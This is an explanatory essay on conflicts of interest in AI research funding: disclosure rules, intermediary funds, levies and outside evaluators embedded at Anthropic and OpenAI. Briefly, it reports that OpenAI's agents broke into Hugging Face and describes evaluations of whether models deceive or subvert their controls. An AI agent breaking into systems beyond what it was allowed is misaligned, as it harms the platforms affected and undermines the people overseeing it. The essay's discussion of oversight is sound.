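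According to *China Science Daily* (2026), they also want journals to give authors a standard checklist, publish the answers with each paper and add disclosures to papers already published. If authors failed to disclose a tie, journals would correct the paper or, if necessary, retract it. More than 200 people had signed by 12 July, including Naomi Oreskes, a historian known for work on how industries manufacture doubt about science.

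O'Connor and Callender explain in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* that philosophy had weak disclosure rules mainly because private money seldom reached the field, but also because philosophers like to think outside forces don't affect them. Foundations such as Koch, Mellon and Templeton later began paying for philosophy, but the discipline still did not adopt rules like those in medicine. There are exceptions, such as the journal Philosophy of Science, whose *Publishing ethics* page requires all authors to declare competing interests.

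O'Connor told *Science* that industry and philosophy had become far more connected in the past five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ philosophers, as The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports, and other philosophers receive grants, fellowships and consulting fees from technology companies. The organisers worry less about fraud than about companies setting the research agenda. For example, a social media company could fund philosophers to ask whether removing posts violates free speech, which would draw attention away from the false posts themselves.

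### Does academic writing already lean against AI?

The philosopher Victor Kumar is enthusiastic about AI, has taken no money from AI companies and thinks journals should require disclosure. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Kumar explains that readers can't simply judge a philosophical argument on its merits, because the author decides which objections to discuss at length and which to dismiss in a sentence, and readers don't see what was left out. Kumar objects only to some details of the letter, such as asking about personal relationships and applying the rule to old papers.

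Kumar's main criticism is that the letter targets the smaller problem. Most AI ethics is already negative, Kumar argues, because journals are more likely to accept articles that criticise AI than articles that praise it, and grants go to people who can point to an ethical problem. Academics also have personal reasons to dislike chatbots, which have forced them to redesign their courses and may lower the value of their expertise. A career that depends on finding fault with AI creates a conflict of interest too. On this view, a few company-funded enthusiasts make the literature less one-sided.

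Other funders also steer research. The Mellon Foundation, which dominates funding for the humanities, decided in 2020 to prioritise social justice in all its grants, and Kumar cites academics who told *The Atlantic* that they had twisted their projects to fit. Kumar thinks disclosure would do little about this, because most of these academics' colleagues share Mellon's outlook and would not discount the work. Ciurria's *UnKoch My Philosophy Department* makes a similar charge against the Koch Foundation, finding a right-wing bias in particular projects it funded.

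Kumar also fears that disclosure will lead to exclusion. The letter ends by inviting journals and departments to consider going beyond disclosure. If AI companies resemble tobacco companies, a disclosure line at the end of a paper is a very weak response, so the comparison supports excluding the philosophers they fund. Disclosure would also identify those philosophers to colleagues who wanted to shun them. Kumar mentions Rebecca Tuvel, whose article on transracialism prompted an open letter demanding its retraction.

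Callender replied in the comments on the post that a small amount of funded work can have a large effect even if most AI ethics is critical. Public and non-profit bodies paid for most of the research linking smoking to lung cancer, yet the tobacco industry's strategy still worked. A handful of scientists had a similar influence on climate change denial, because industry-funded reports reached Congress, local commissions and the press. Kumar responded that professional and social incentives still distort philosophy more than company funding does, and in the opposite direction.

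Kumar may be right about the direction of the bias, but offers a list of critical topics and an argument about incentives rather than a count of papers. Opposite biases also don't cancel out when they concern different questions. A hundred papers on algorithmic bias would not correct one misleading company-funded paper about lonely teenagers. Callender's examples come from science, where a single doubtful study can delay a law. Philosophy papers rarely have that power, so Callender's argument applies more strongly to company-funded experiments and economic studies.

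On exclusion, Callender replied that the letter asks for "transparency, not disassociation", meaning that philosophers should tell readers about the money but need not refuse it. Callender thinks refusal is right in some special cases, such as tobacco money in public health, and points to steps between disclosure and refusal, such as stricter committees for reviewing gifts. This should reassure most funded philosophers, though Callender can't speak for everyone who signed.

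### What counts as a tie?

Much of the practical dispute concerned travel. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the letter and has industry ties, doubted that anyone could work out who had sponsored 20 years of conference trips. O'Connor answered that professors in California already have to disclose travel that private funders pay for. Lin objected that this applies only to some employees and to trips under a research grant, and that neither *Science* nor *Nature* mentions travel in its policy. Callender pointed out that drug companies used to take doctors to Paris and the Bahamas. Another commenter suggested a personal register of interests, which an author could update after each trip and cite in every paper.

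Consulting is easier to classify because the letter covers both paid and unpaid work, but secrecy is a harder problem. A company's contract may forbid disclosure that a journal requires, as OpenAI's did for a time with the FrontierMath benchmark, so researchers would have to settle what they can disclose before signing.

Free credits would also count, as access to models. But OpenAI plans to give 100,000 academics free use of ChatGPT, and if all of them declared it in every paper, readers would soon ignore the declarations. The letter's test of relevance would help, because a geneticist who uses a free account to tidy some code would have nothing to declare, while a psychologist studying ChatGPT with free credits would. Researchers could also help readers by stating how much the support was worth, whether the company could still end it, and whether anyone there had reviewed the paper.

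Journals also have to enforce their rules, which they can't do for ties they don't know about. Retraction Watch's *When it comes to conflicts of interest, affiliations are apparently no smoking gun* (2025) describes a correction in *Toxicology Reports* to papers by employees of the tobacco company Philip Morris International. The employees had named their employer, and all but one of the papers had named the company as funder, but the publisher also required a separate statement of competing interests. These cases were easy because the ties were already in print. In leading social media research, about half the articles had a tie that should have been disclosed, but readers could have spotted one in only a fifth.

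### Do warned readers judge better?

Cain's doctoral dissertation (2005) sets out three conditions for disclosure to work: readers must be able to estimate how far a conflict has influenced the advice, they must be able to correct for it, and the disclosure itself must do no damage. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested these conditions with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and the dissertation gives the figures.

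The 147 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, played either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's written suggestion and guessed the value. They earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. In one group with this conflict, estimators read a disclosure of it in large bold type under the suggestion.

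| Average per jar (true value $18.16) | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, no notice | Adviser gains from high guesses, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
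| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they have warned the other person, and may also exaggerate to make up for the scepticism they expect. After the warning, estimators moved about $2.50 further from the advice, which was not enough to offset the $4 rise in the advice itself.

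The experiment is stronger evidence about advisers than about the people they advised. The fall in estimators' earnings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). Students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them closer to the true value. Estimators whose advisers had an undisclosed conflict did about as well as those whose advisers had none.

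Cain describes a second experiment, with 261 people and four real houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,000. A later replication also found that disclosure made the advice more biased. Both experiments found little or no effect on the accuracy of the people being advised, but when the two were combined, those people earned less if their advisers disclosed.

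*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three other experiments, in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation, when the people they advised could punish them, and when a professional norm put clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. In medicine, doctors with a conflict of interest usually believe their own advice, and patients can't easily tell whether it is biased.

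That objection also applies to research, where an author can choose between two defensible methods without lying. The exaggeration may apply less, because an author doesn't earn more each time a reader believes the paper, and reviewers can strike out an overblown claim.

Readers also face a calculation that a funding statement doesn't help them with. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a chatbot does or doesn't make teenagers lonelier, and then a study finds no effect. If the study's method would detect a real harm 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance that the chatbot is harmful falls to

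0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 17%.

If the method would detect a real harm 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.95), or about 42%. Disclosing that OpenAI paid for the study might make readers suspect the weaker method, but it doesn't show which one the researchers used.

Disclosure can also reassure people too much. In an online experiment reported in *Current policies governing editorial conflicts of interest are ineffective* (2023), journal editors' conflicts of interest affected people's trust in a paper's finding, and public disclosure removed the effect. Disclosure didn't change the conflict itself, so the trust it restored may have been undeserved.

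*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that one remedy was to show people biased and unbiased advice side by side. A journal could similarly print a company-funded study next to an independent one on the same question, if someone had funded the independent study.

### The register of payments to doctors

US law goes further than journals do. Under the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, drug and device companies report their payments and gifts to doctors, and the government publishes the reports, so the record doesn't depend on a doctor's memory or honesty.

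*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews studies of laws that require companies to disclose payments to doctors. The federal law had little effect on the average payment, and companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that required payments to be public, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. A disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. But prescriptions fell for generics as well as for brands, which companies have more reason to promote, so doctors may simply have become more cautious. The prescription figures alone can't show whether patients were better off.

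A similar register for AI might lead professors with $1,000 in credits to give them up, while those with million-dollar grants accepted the publicity. The researchers still listed would be those who depended most on the company. That would still be useful to know, and unlike a note at the end of a paper, the register could include projects that never led to a paper.

If OpenAI funded only studies of ChatGPT and homework, each paper could disclose its funding perfectly, and someone reading one of them still wouldn't see that OpenAI had funded no studies of loneliness. A register of funded studies would show that gap, but not which proposals OpenAI had rejected or which ones researchers had been too cautious to submit. Journal disclosure rules also don't cover the white papers, newspaper articles and testimony through which much funded work reaches officials.

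### Refusing the money

*COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* reports that Don Moore, one of the researchers behind the coin-jar experiment, concluded from it that people should try to eliminate conflicts of interest, not only disclose them. Some universities and journals have done this with tobacco. Callender reports in *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)?* that Harvard's school of public health banned tobacco funding in 2002 and its medical school in 2004. Johns Hopkins and Ohio State followed. Some journals also stopped reviewing tobacco-funded research.

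Most universities have no such ban. Stanford rejected one, and in 2007 the University of California's Senate Council voted 43 to 4 against one, citing academic freedom. University of California researchers can still accept tobacco money, but it triggers a special review. Such a review is a sensible compromise when the evidence against a funder is mixed, because the university can examine each offer without banning the funder.

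Both sides appeal to academic freedom. Supporters of a ban want to protect researchers from a funder's influence, while opponents say researchers should choose their own funders. A ban can end research on a subject if nobody else will pay for it, even though it doesn't forbid the subject itself. For more than two decades, a US law kept federal money out of research on gun control, while private funders kept the work going.

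Callender nevertheless thinks bans are permissible, and compares a university to a ruler who hires advisers for their honest opinions. The ruler would be irrational to let outsiders who want to mislead the court pay those advisers. Callender's test is therefore how a funder behaves rather than how harmful its product is, so a solar company could fail it and a company with a dangerous product could pass. Warning signs include suppressing results, ghostwriting papers, attacking critics and hiding funding behind secrecy contracts. OpenAI's secrecy over FrontierMath would be a warning sign, but one contract is much less serious than the long campaign of deception that tobacco companies ran.

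Individual AI researchers have sometimes refused company funding. In 2021 Luke Stark, a professor at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 award from Google to protest its firing of the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. In September 2026 criticism from researchers at the California Institute of Technology led OpenAI to withdraw its sponsorship of a mathematics event there, Inc. Russia reported. Mathematicians were then in dispute with AI companies over how the companies publish and credit proofs.

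Refusing company funding costs the researcher money and may not make the field more independent. In the earlier example of 100 research groups, half have a method that is better at detecting harm. If a company offers to double every group's output and all of them accept, the share of studies that find harm stays at 55%. If the fifty with the better method refuse on principle and the others accept, the share falls to 47%, the same as if the company had funded only the groups with the weaker method. A ban covering all the groups would avoid this, as would public money for the groups that refused.

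How much a research group loses by refusing company support also depends on what the company offers. A group that turns down $1,000 in OpenAI credits can buy the same access, but it can't buy OpenAI's records of how teenagers use ChatGPT.

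## Can a company give support without keeping control?

A company such as OpenAI can pay for research without choosing the researchers, reading their drafts or deciding when the money stops, if it hands those powers to somebody else. Companies usually do this through an intermediary that receives their money and decides for itself which research to fund. A company can also pay in advance, or a government can make it pay. Some research needs access to the inside of a company as well as money, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators written rights of access. In most of these arrangements, the company can still refuse to give again.

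### Letting someone else choose the projects

In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute created to pay for outside alignment research. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence how the fund selects projects and only lets it pay for more of the proposals that experts have already reviewed. Because the review came first, this promise is easy to believe, at least for this round.

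The Alignment Project awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money. The other backers include government bodies in Canada and Australia, several charities, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Because the fund is pooled, no particular project depends on OpenAI's contribution, so a grantee who criticises OpenAI has much less to fear than a professor who holds OpenAI credits.

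OpenAI still chose which fund to support. The Alignment Project pays for work in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cryptography on a problem that OpenAI wants solved. It would be unlikely to fund a psychologist who studies whether ChatGPT makes teenagers lonelier. A company can choose the subject by choosing an intermediary, even if others make every individual grant decision. The intermediary may also hesitate to fund a project that would annoy a donor it hopes to ask again, though this matters less if the donor provides a fifth of the budget rather than nearly all of it.

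The Simons Foundation, a large American charity that funds mathematics and basic science, has a similar arrangement with two companies. In October 2026 it launched a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with AI (Simons Foundation, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic committed $5 million each, leaving the foundation to provide the other $5 million. The foundation will manage and award the money, partly through an open call for proposals, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). Anthropic's $5 million includes computing and access to Claude as well as money, so its cash contribution is smaller.

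OpenAI announced its $5m pledge during the mathematicians' dispute with AI companies over proofs. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) quotes the Association for Human Mathematics' complaint that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". OpenAI wants the money to help mathematicians examine and build on results produced by AI, including OpenAI's own. It is therefore paying people to check its work, and it gains if they spend their time on its theorems rather than others.

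The conflict of interest is milder here than in research on ChatGPT's users, because mathematicians can find each other's errors in judging a proof. The foundation also has billions of dollars and would survive losing both companies' support. Its president, David Spergel, said the community should lead the discussion of these tools, "not any single company or institution". The workshops may make that possible. The free models and computing are harder to replace, and the companies will also provide them to researchers the foundation supports in other sciences.

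### What happens when the intermediary closes

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, their joint industry body. Several charities and one individual donor also contributed, bringing the total to more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, administered the fund at first, so the companies did not run it themselves. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the institute as independent.

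Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum could have looked for another outside administrator, but it took over the fund itself, as its *AI Safety Fund* explains. The companies whose models the grantees study now manage the grants through their own association. This could have happened without anyone planning it, because the fund's independence depended on one organisation staying open. In 2023, the companies could have added a clause naming a successor at no cost.

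In December 2025 the fund announced more than $5 million for 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists four universities among them. Three other grantees, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty, were also evaluating Anthropic or OpenAI from close up by late 2026. These are small organisations in a small field, so some overlap is hard to avoid, but an evaluator that hopes for another grant from the fund has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it evaluates.

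The Forum plans to spend the fund's last few million dollars on narrowly defined projects that address urgent problems in AI safety and security. That may be a good use of the money, but the companies' own body now defines the problems and manages the fund, so the fund is no longer an intermediary.

As this fund shows, pooling also gives researchers no protection when a finding hurts all the companies at once. If one company holds a grudge against a researcher, the others can keep paying, but evidence that chatbots in general make teenagers lonelier would be as unwelcome at Google as at OpenAI.

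### An institute with two paymasters

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston addressed the problem of company control by bringing in a funder with different interests. It has studied the health effects of air pollution since 1980, and its core funding comes in roughly equal parts from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and from car and engine makers. The EPA sets pollution limits that the companies must meet, so the two often want different answers. HEI's first chairman was Archibald Cox, the lawyer who had investigated President Nixon over Watergate.

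HEI also splits the scientific decisions. One committee of outside scientists chooses the studies and follows their progress. Another, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the finished work and writes a commentary. HEI publishes the commentary with the results, whichever side the results favour. This keeps the final judgement away from the committee that chose the study, which would have some reason to defend it.

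The best-known test of this question came in the late 1990s. In 1993 Harvard researchers had published the Six Cities study, which followed about 8,100 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other factors, they found the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied on such findings when it tightened its limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised participants confidentiality.

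Harvard asked HEI to arrange a reanalysis. A team under the statistician Daniel Krewski, with no stake in the original result, got access to the records, checked them against the original documents and ran the analysis again. In 2000 it reported that the death rate was 28% higher, close to the original figure. The link between fine particles and deaths held up under many other statistical models and was stronger among people with less education. The reanalysis confirmed one of the most expensive findings the vehicle industry ever faced, although vehicle makers had helped fund HEI.

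The reanalysis worked because someone other than the critics could look at confidential data, and both sides had agreed beforehand to trust the institute. A similar institute could check AI companies' research. If OpenAI published a study concluding that ChatGPT doesn't harm teenagers, an outside team could check it against the company's records of users' conversations without making them public.

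HEI's design is harder to copy than it looks from its rules. Car makers had a reason to fund it because the EPA was going to regulate them anyway and would only accept evidence it trusted. No US agency has comparable power over chatbots' effects on their users. Car makers can also stop paying when they choose, and the public half of HEI's budget depends on the EPA's priorities. An agency's priorities can change quickly, as NSF's grant terminations in 2025 showed. An AI institute modeled on HEI would be safer with money from more than one government.

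### Money that the company can't take back

An intermediary with a one-year budget has the same problem as a doctoral student with a one-year award. Longer commitments help, but many are promises of future payment. In 2019 Facebook pledged $7.5 million over five years for an institute on AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich. Such a pledge lets a university hire people for longer than an annual gift does, but the company still holds the later instalments.

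Paying the whole sum at the start removes the company's power to stop a project, as a Google gift does on a small scale. It also removes the company's only easy remedy if the project goes badly, so companies have a fair reason to dislike it. The university or an outside panel should have the power to stop a failing project instead, because neither loses customers if the results are bad for the company.

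An endowment goes further. The university or foundation invests the money and spends only part of the return, so the funding can last indefinitely. The price is high. If OpenAI's $7.5 million had gone into an endowment that paid out 4% a year, it would have produced

$7,500,000 × 0.04 = $300,000 a year.

That is the cost of one experiment like the one that a researcher surveyed by Bo and colleagues had to abandon. The same money, spent at once, paid for about twelve alignment projects. A company that wants quick progress will prefer the twelve projects. But one guaranteed experiment a year may be worth more for a subject that the company might later regret funding.

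The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany is a large and old example. The federal government and the state of Lower Saxony created it in 1961, when they settled who owned the Volkswagen car company and sold most of it to the public. The proceeds became the foundation's capital. The foundation pays for research in every discipline, and the car company doesn't run it and can't cut it off. But the governments gave up that money, and Volkswagen had no say. It is hard to find an AI company that has given a university a large endowment to study the company's own products.

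Credits can't be endowed at all, because a university can't invest them.

A levy removes a company's choice about whether to give. Britain used to rely on voluntary donations from gambling companies to pay for research on gambling harm, and critics complained for years that the industry had too much influence over the research. Since April 2025, the companies have had to pay a levy of between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep from customers' bets, depending on the type of business. The government expected it to raise about £100 million a year. A fifth of the money is for research overseen by UK Research and Innovation, a public agency. Gambling companies can't choose the researchers or withhold payment because they dislike a study.

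A levy of 0.1% on AI companies' revenue would raise $10 million a year for every $10 billion they earn, as much as the whole AI Safety Fund. But a government would control the money, with the risks that NSF's grantees know well. Public research agencies could reduce those risks by committing the money for several years and publishing their reasons for ending a grant. The levy still wouldn't give researchers access to companies' records.

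| Arrangement | Who selects the research | Who pays | Can a company stop giving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute, after expert review | Governments, companies and charities | Yes, but OpenAI gave only about a fifth |
| Simons mathematics initiative | Simons Foundation | The foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, and the foundation has its own money |
| AI Safety Fund | Managed by the companies' own Forum since 2025 | Four companies and some donors | Yes |
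| Health Effects Institute | Committee of outside scientists | EPA and vehicle makers, about half each | Yes, and so can the EPA |
| Volkswagen Foundation | The foundation | Returns on its capital | No |
| British gambling levy | Public research agency | Gambling companies, by law | No, unless the law changes |

### Foundations that own part of the company

A charitable foundation has no product to sell, which makes it seem like a natural intermediary. It is less reassuring in that role when its wealth consists of shares in the company that researchers want to study.

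The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is the extreme case. It took that name when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and it then held about 26% of the company, a stake worth around $130 billion. It appoints the company's directors, and most of its own directors also sat on the company's board. It announced plans to spend $25 billion, a sum few public agencies could match, on health research and on protecting society against the risks of AI.

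Suppose the foundation considers a $1 million study of whether ChatGPT makes teenagers lonelier. If the study caused a 1% fall in the company's value, the foundation would lose $1.3 billion. Even if there were only a one in a thousand chance of that, the expected loss would be

$1,300,000,000 × 0.001 = $1.3 million,

which is more than the study itself. Nobody at the foundation has to make this calculation for it to matter. A loss in the company's value would leave less money for cancer research, so a director who cared only about patients would still have a reason to prefer good news about ChatGPT.

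The foundation's legal purpose, however, is to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and its directors could reasonably conclude that this requires them to find out whether the product hurts children. It might also fund a good deal of disease research that doesn't affect OpenAI's sales, where the conflict of interest is small. But it should not be the main funder of research on ChatGPT.

Smaller versions of the problem are common. Jaan Tallinn, the individual donor to the AI Safety Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Nvidia's chief executive has a family foundation that donates computing on machines built with Nvidia's chips. Both donors may want honest research, but they also have money at stake in the industry.

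A foundation can get out of this position by selling its shares. Britain's Wellcome Trust was once the sole owner of a drug company, also called Wellcome. It began selling its shares in 1986 and sold its remaining stake to a rival, Glaxo, in 1995. After that, the trust's wealth depended much less on the company's profits. The OpenAI Foundation could also sell its shares gradually, but it would give up some of its control over OpenAI, which many people regard as a safeguard. Until it sells, it could give part of its money, with no conditions, to a body that owns no AI shares.

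### Outside evaluators inside the company

Funding alone doesn't let outsiders see how a company trains or monitors its models. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access. The agreements negotiated afterward contain the most detailed written rights that frontier AI companies have given outsiders.

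Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. METR will publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can't veto them, though it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR may then say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified, without revealing what was removed.

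Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone in the top one. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence from the company among the things evaluators need, and Infobae reports that the list also includes freedom to publish observations without prior restrictions. SecureBio's position falls short of that standard, although Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's rights after the current review.

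OpenAI's arrangement, announced on 16 November, gives four organisations separate tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. It has a team of six for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

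| | SecureBio at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert their controls |
| Limits on access | A narrow review | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods, and approved employees |
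| Publication | Needs approval | No veto, but redactions in set categories | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Comment on redactions | Needs approval, like the rest | Can dispute them publicly | Can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that terms like these don't meet the pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September.

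OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also include disclosure periods, which can delay publication, and cooling-off periods for conflicts of interest.

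The right to complain about a redaction is worth more than it may seem, because it turns a company's refusal into information. It is still weak information. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a report contained something bad about the company. Suppose too that companies remove evidence from 60% of such reports and, for legitimate reasons such as trade secrets, from 30% of the others. When the reader learns that evidence is missing, the chance of something bad rises to

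(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 33%.

So readers learn more from an evaluator's statement that it disagreed with the removal than from the gap in the report, and a term in the agreement that allows such a statement is worth insisting on.

These rights differ from academic freedom. A professor with tenure and a public grant can choose a question the company would dislike, spend five years on it and give the data to a rival who doubts the answer. Apollo agreed on its questions with OpenAI, has four months, and may be unable to show readers the evidence. Its position is closer to an auditor's. That may be good enough for checking whether a company's account of its own safety is true, and six people inside the company could learn more in four months than a university team could learn from outside in years. The psychologist needs a different kind of access, because a study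 of lonely teenagers requires something like customer data, which METR can't see at Anthropic.

The evaluators also depend on the company's willingness to continue. In September, before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The October terms answer part of the criticism by letting METR publish without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiner or end the visits.

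*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses expert bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements. It argues that outside evaluation usually happens when a company opts in or pays for it, and that the company controls the terms either way. An evaluator that takes no money may still face limits on what it can report, and one that takes money has a conflict of interest. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues also worry that if evaluators get used to working inside companies, evaluation will come to serve developers more than the schools, hospitals and employers that use their products.

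Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote independent evaluation, so they could gain from laws that require more of it. But their argument doesn't depend on their motives, and recent laws partly address it. A California law passed in September 2026 lets a state agency decide which organisations qualify as independent verifiers, but doesn't require any company to use one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, but those audits cover catastrophic risks, so a company could pass them without anyone checking how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers.

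## Could researchers study AI systems without a company's permission?

Evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation, which most academics will never get. Without one, a researcher can study an open-weight model, use public computers, buy access like any customer, or claim a legal right to a company's data. The first three options can answer many questions about how AI models behave. Only the legal right might give researchers access to OpenAI's records of lonely teenagers, and nobody had obtained data that way by September 2026.

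### Open-weight models

A university that has downloaded an open-weight model keeps its copy. Unlike ChatGPT customers, the university's researchers can watch the numbers inside the model as it processes a sentence, retrain it to see what changes, and let another team repeat the work on an identical copy years later.

The best open models now trail the best closed ones by only months. On 3 December 2026 the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Such gaps hardly matter for most research on how language models work. They matter more to someone looking for a dangerous new ability,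 which will probably appear first in a closed model.

The best open-weight models are free to download but expensive to run. Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same family, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 1,000 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 holds 80, so a researcher needs at least

1,000 / 80 = 12.5, or 13 chips,

before leaving any room for the work itself. The typical academic in the 2024 survey could use about four. Compressing the parameters to half a byte would cut the number to seven, with some risk of changing the behaviour under study. Many academics therefore work on smaller models.

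Findings on an open-weight model may also not apply to ChatGPT, which is a model plus OpenAI's instructions, filters and memory of earlier conversations. If an open-weight model advises a lonely teenager to avoid friends, ChatGPT might do the same, because developers train their models in similar ways, or OpenAI may have already noticed the problem and fixed it. The finding is a good reason to test ChatGPT itself. Researchers also can't use the downloaded model to learn how often real teenagers ask for such advice, because it doesn't come with ChatGPT's users.

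Most open-weight developers are companies too. If Moonshot AI, Meta and Amazon stopped publishing new models, research on the old ones would slowly become less relevant. Most also keep their training data private, but the non-profit Allen Institute for AI releases the training data and code for its OLMo models, so researchers can trace a behaviour back to the text that may have caused it.

### Public computing

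Public computing schemes let academics run larger open-weight models, or train modest ones from scratch to see when a behaviour first appears. Academics can't run Claude or ChatGPT through these schemes without the developer's agreement. Companies also supply part of most of the schemes, in different ways.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began in January 2024 as a pilot that linked researchers with companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026). The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. By then, NSF had invited bids to run a permanent operations centre. In September 2026 it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

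The $35 million award covers five years (Bruch, 2026), or $7 million a year. That would be less than $9,000 a year for each of the pilot's roughly 800 research projects. The centre will spend it on coordinating the organisations that supply computing, running a national portal and training users, so the computing itself has to come from elsewhere. More than 25 companies took part in the pilot, and private suppliers will remain part of the scheme, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. Researchers apply through the portal instead of asking OpenAI directly, which should make it harder for a company to favour friendly researchers. But both companies and the government can still leave. Congress has not formally established the resource, although a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to do so.

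New York's Empire AI depends less on company goodwill. The state and a group of universities set it up in 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private money, including some from the Simons Foundation. The universities control the machines, which are at the University at Buffalo, and Nvidia's only role was to sell the chips.

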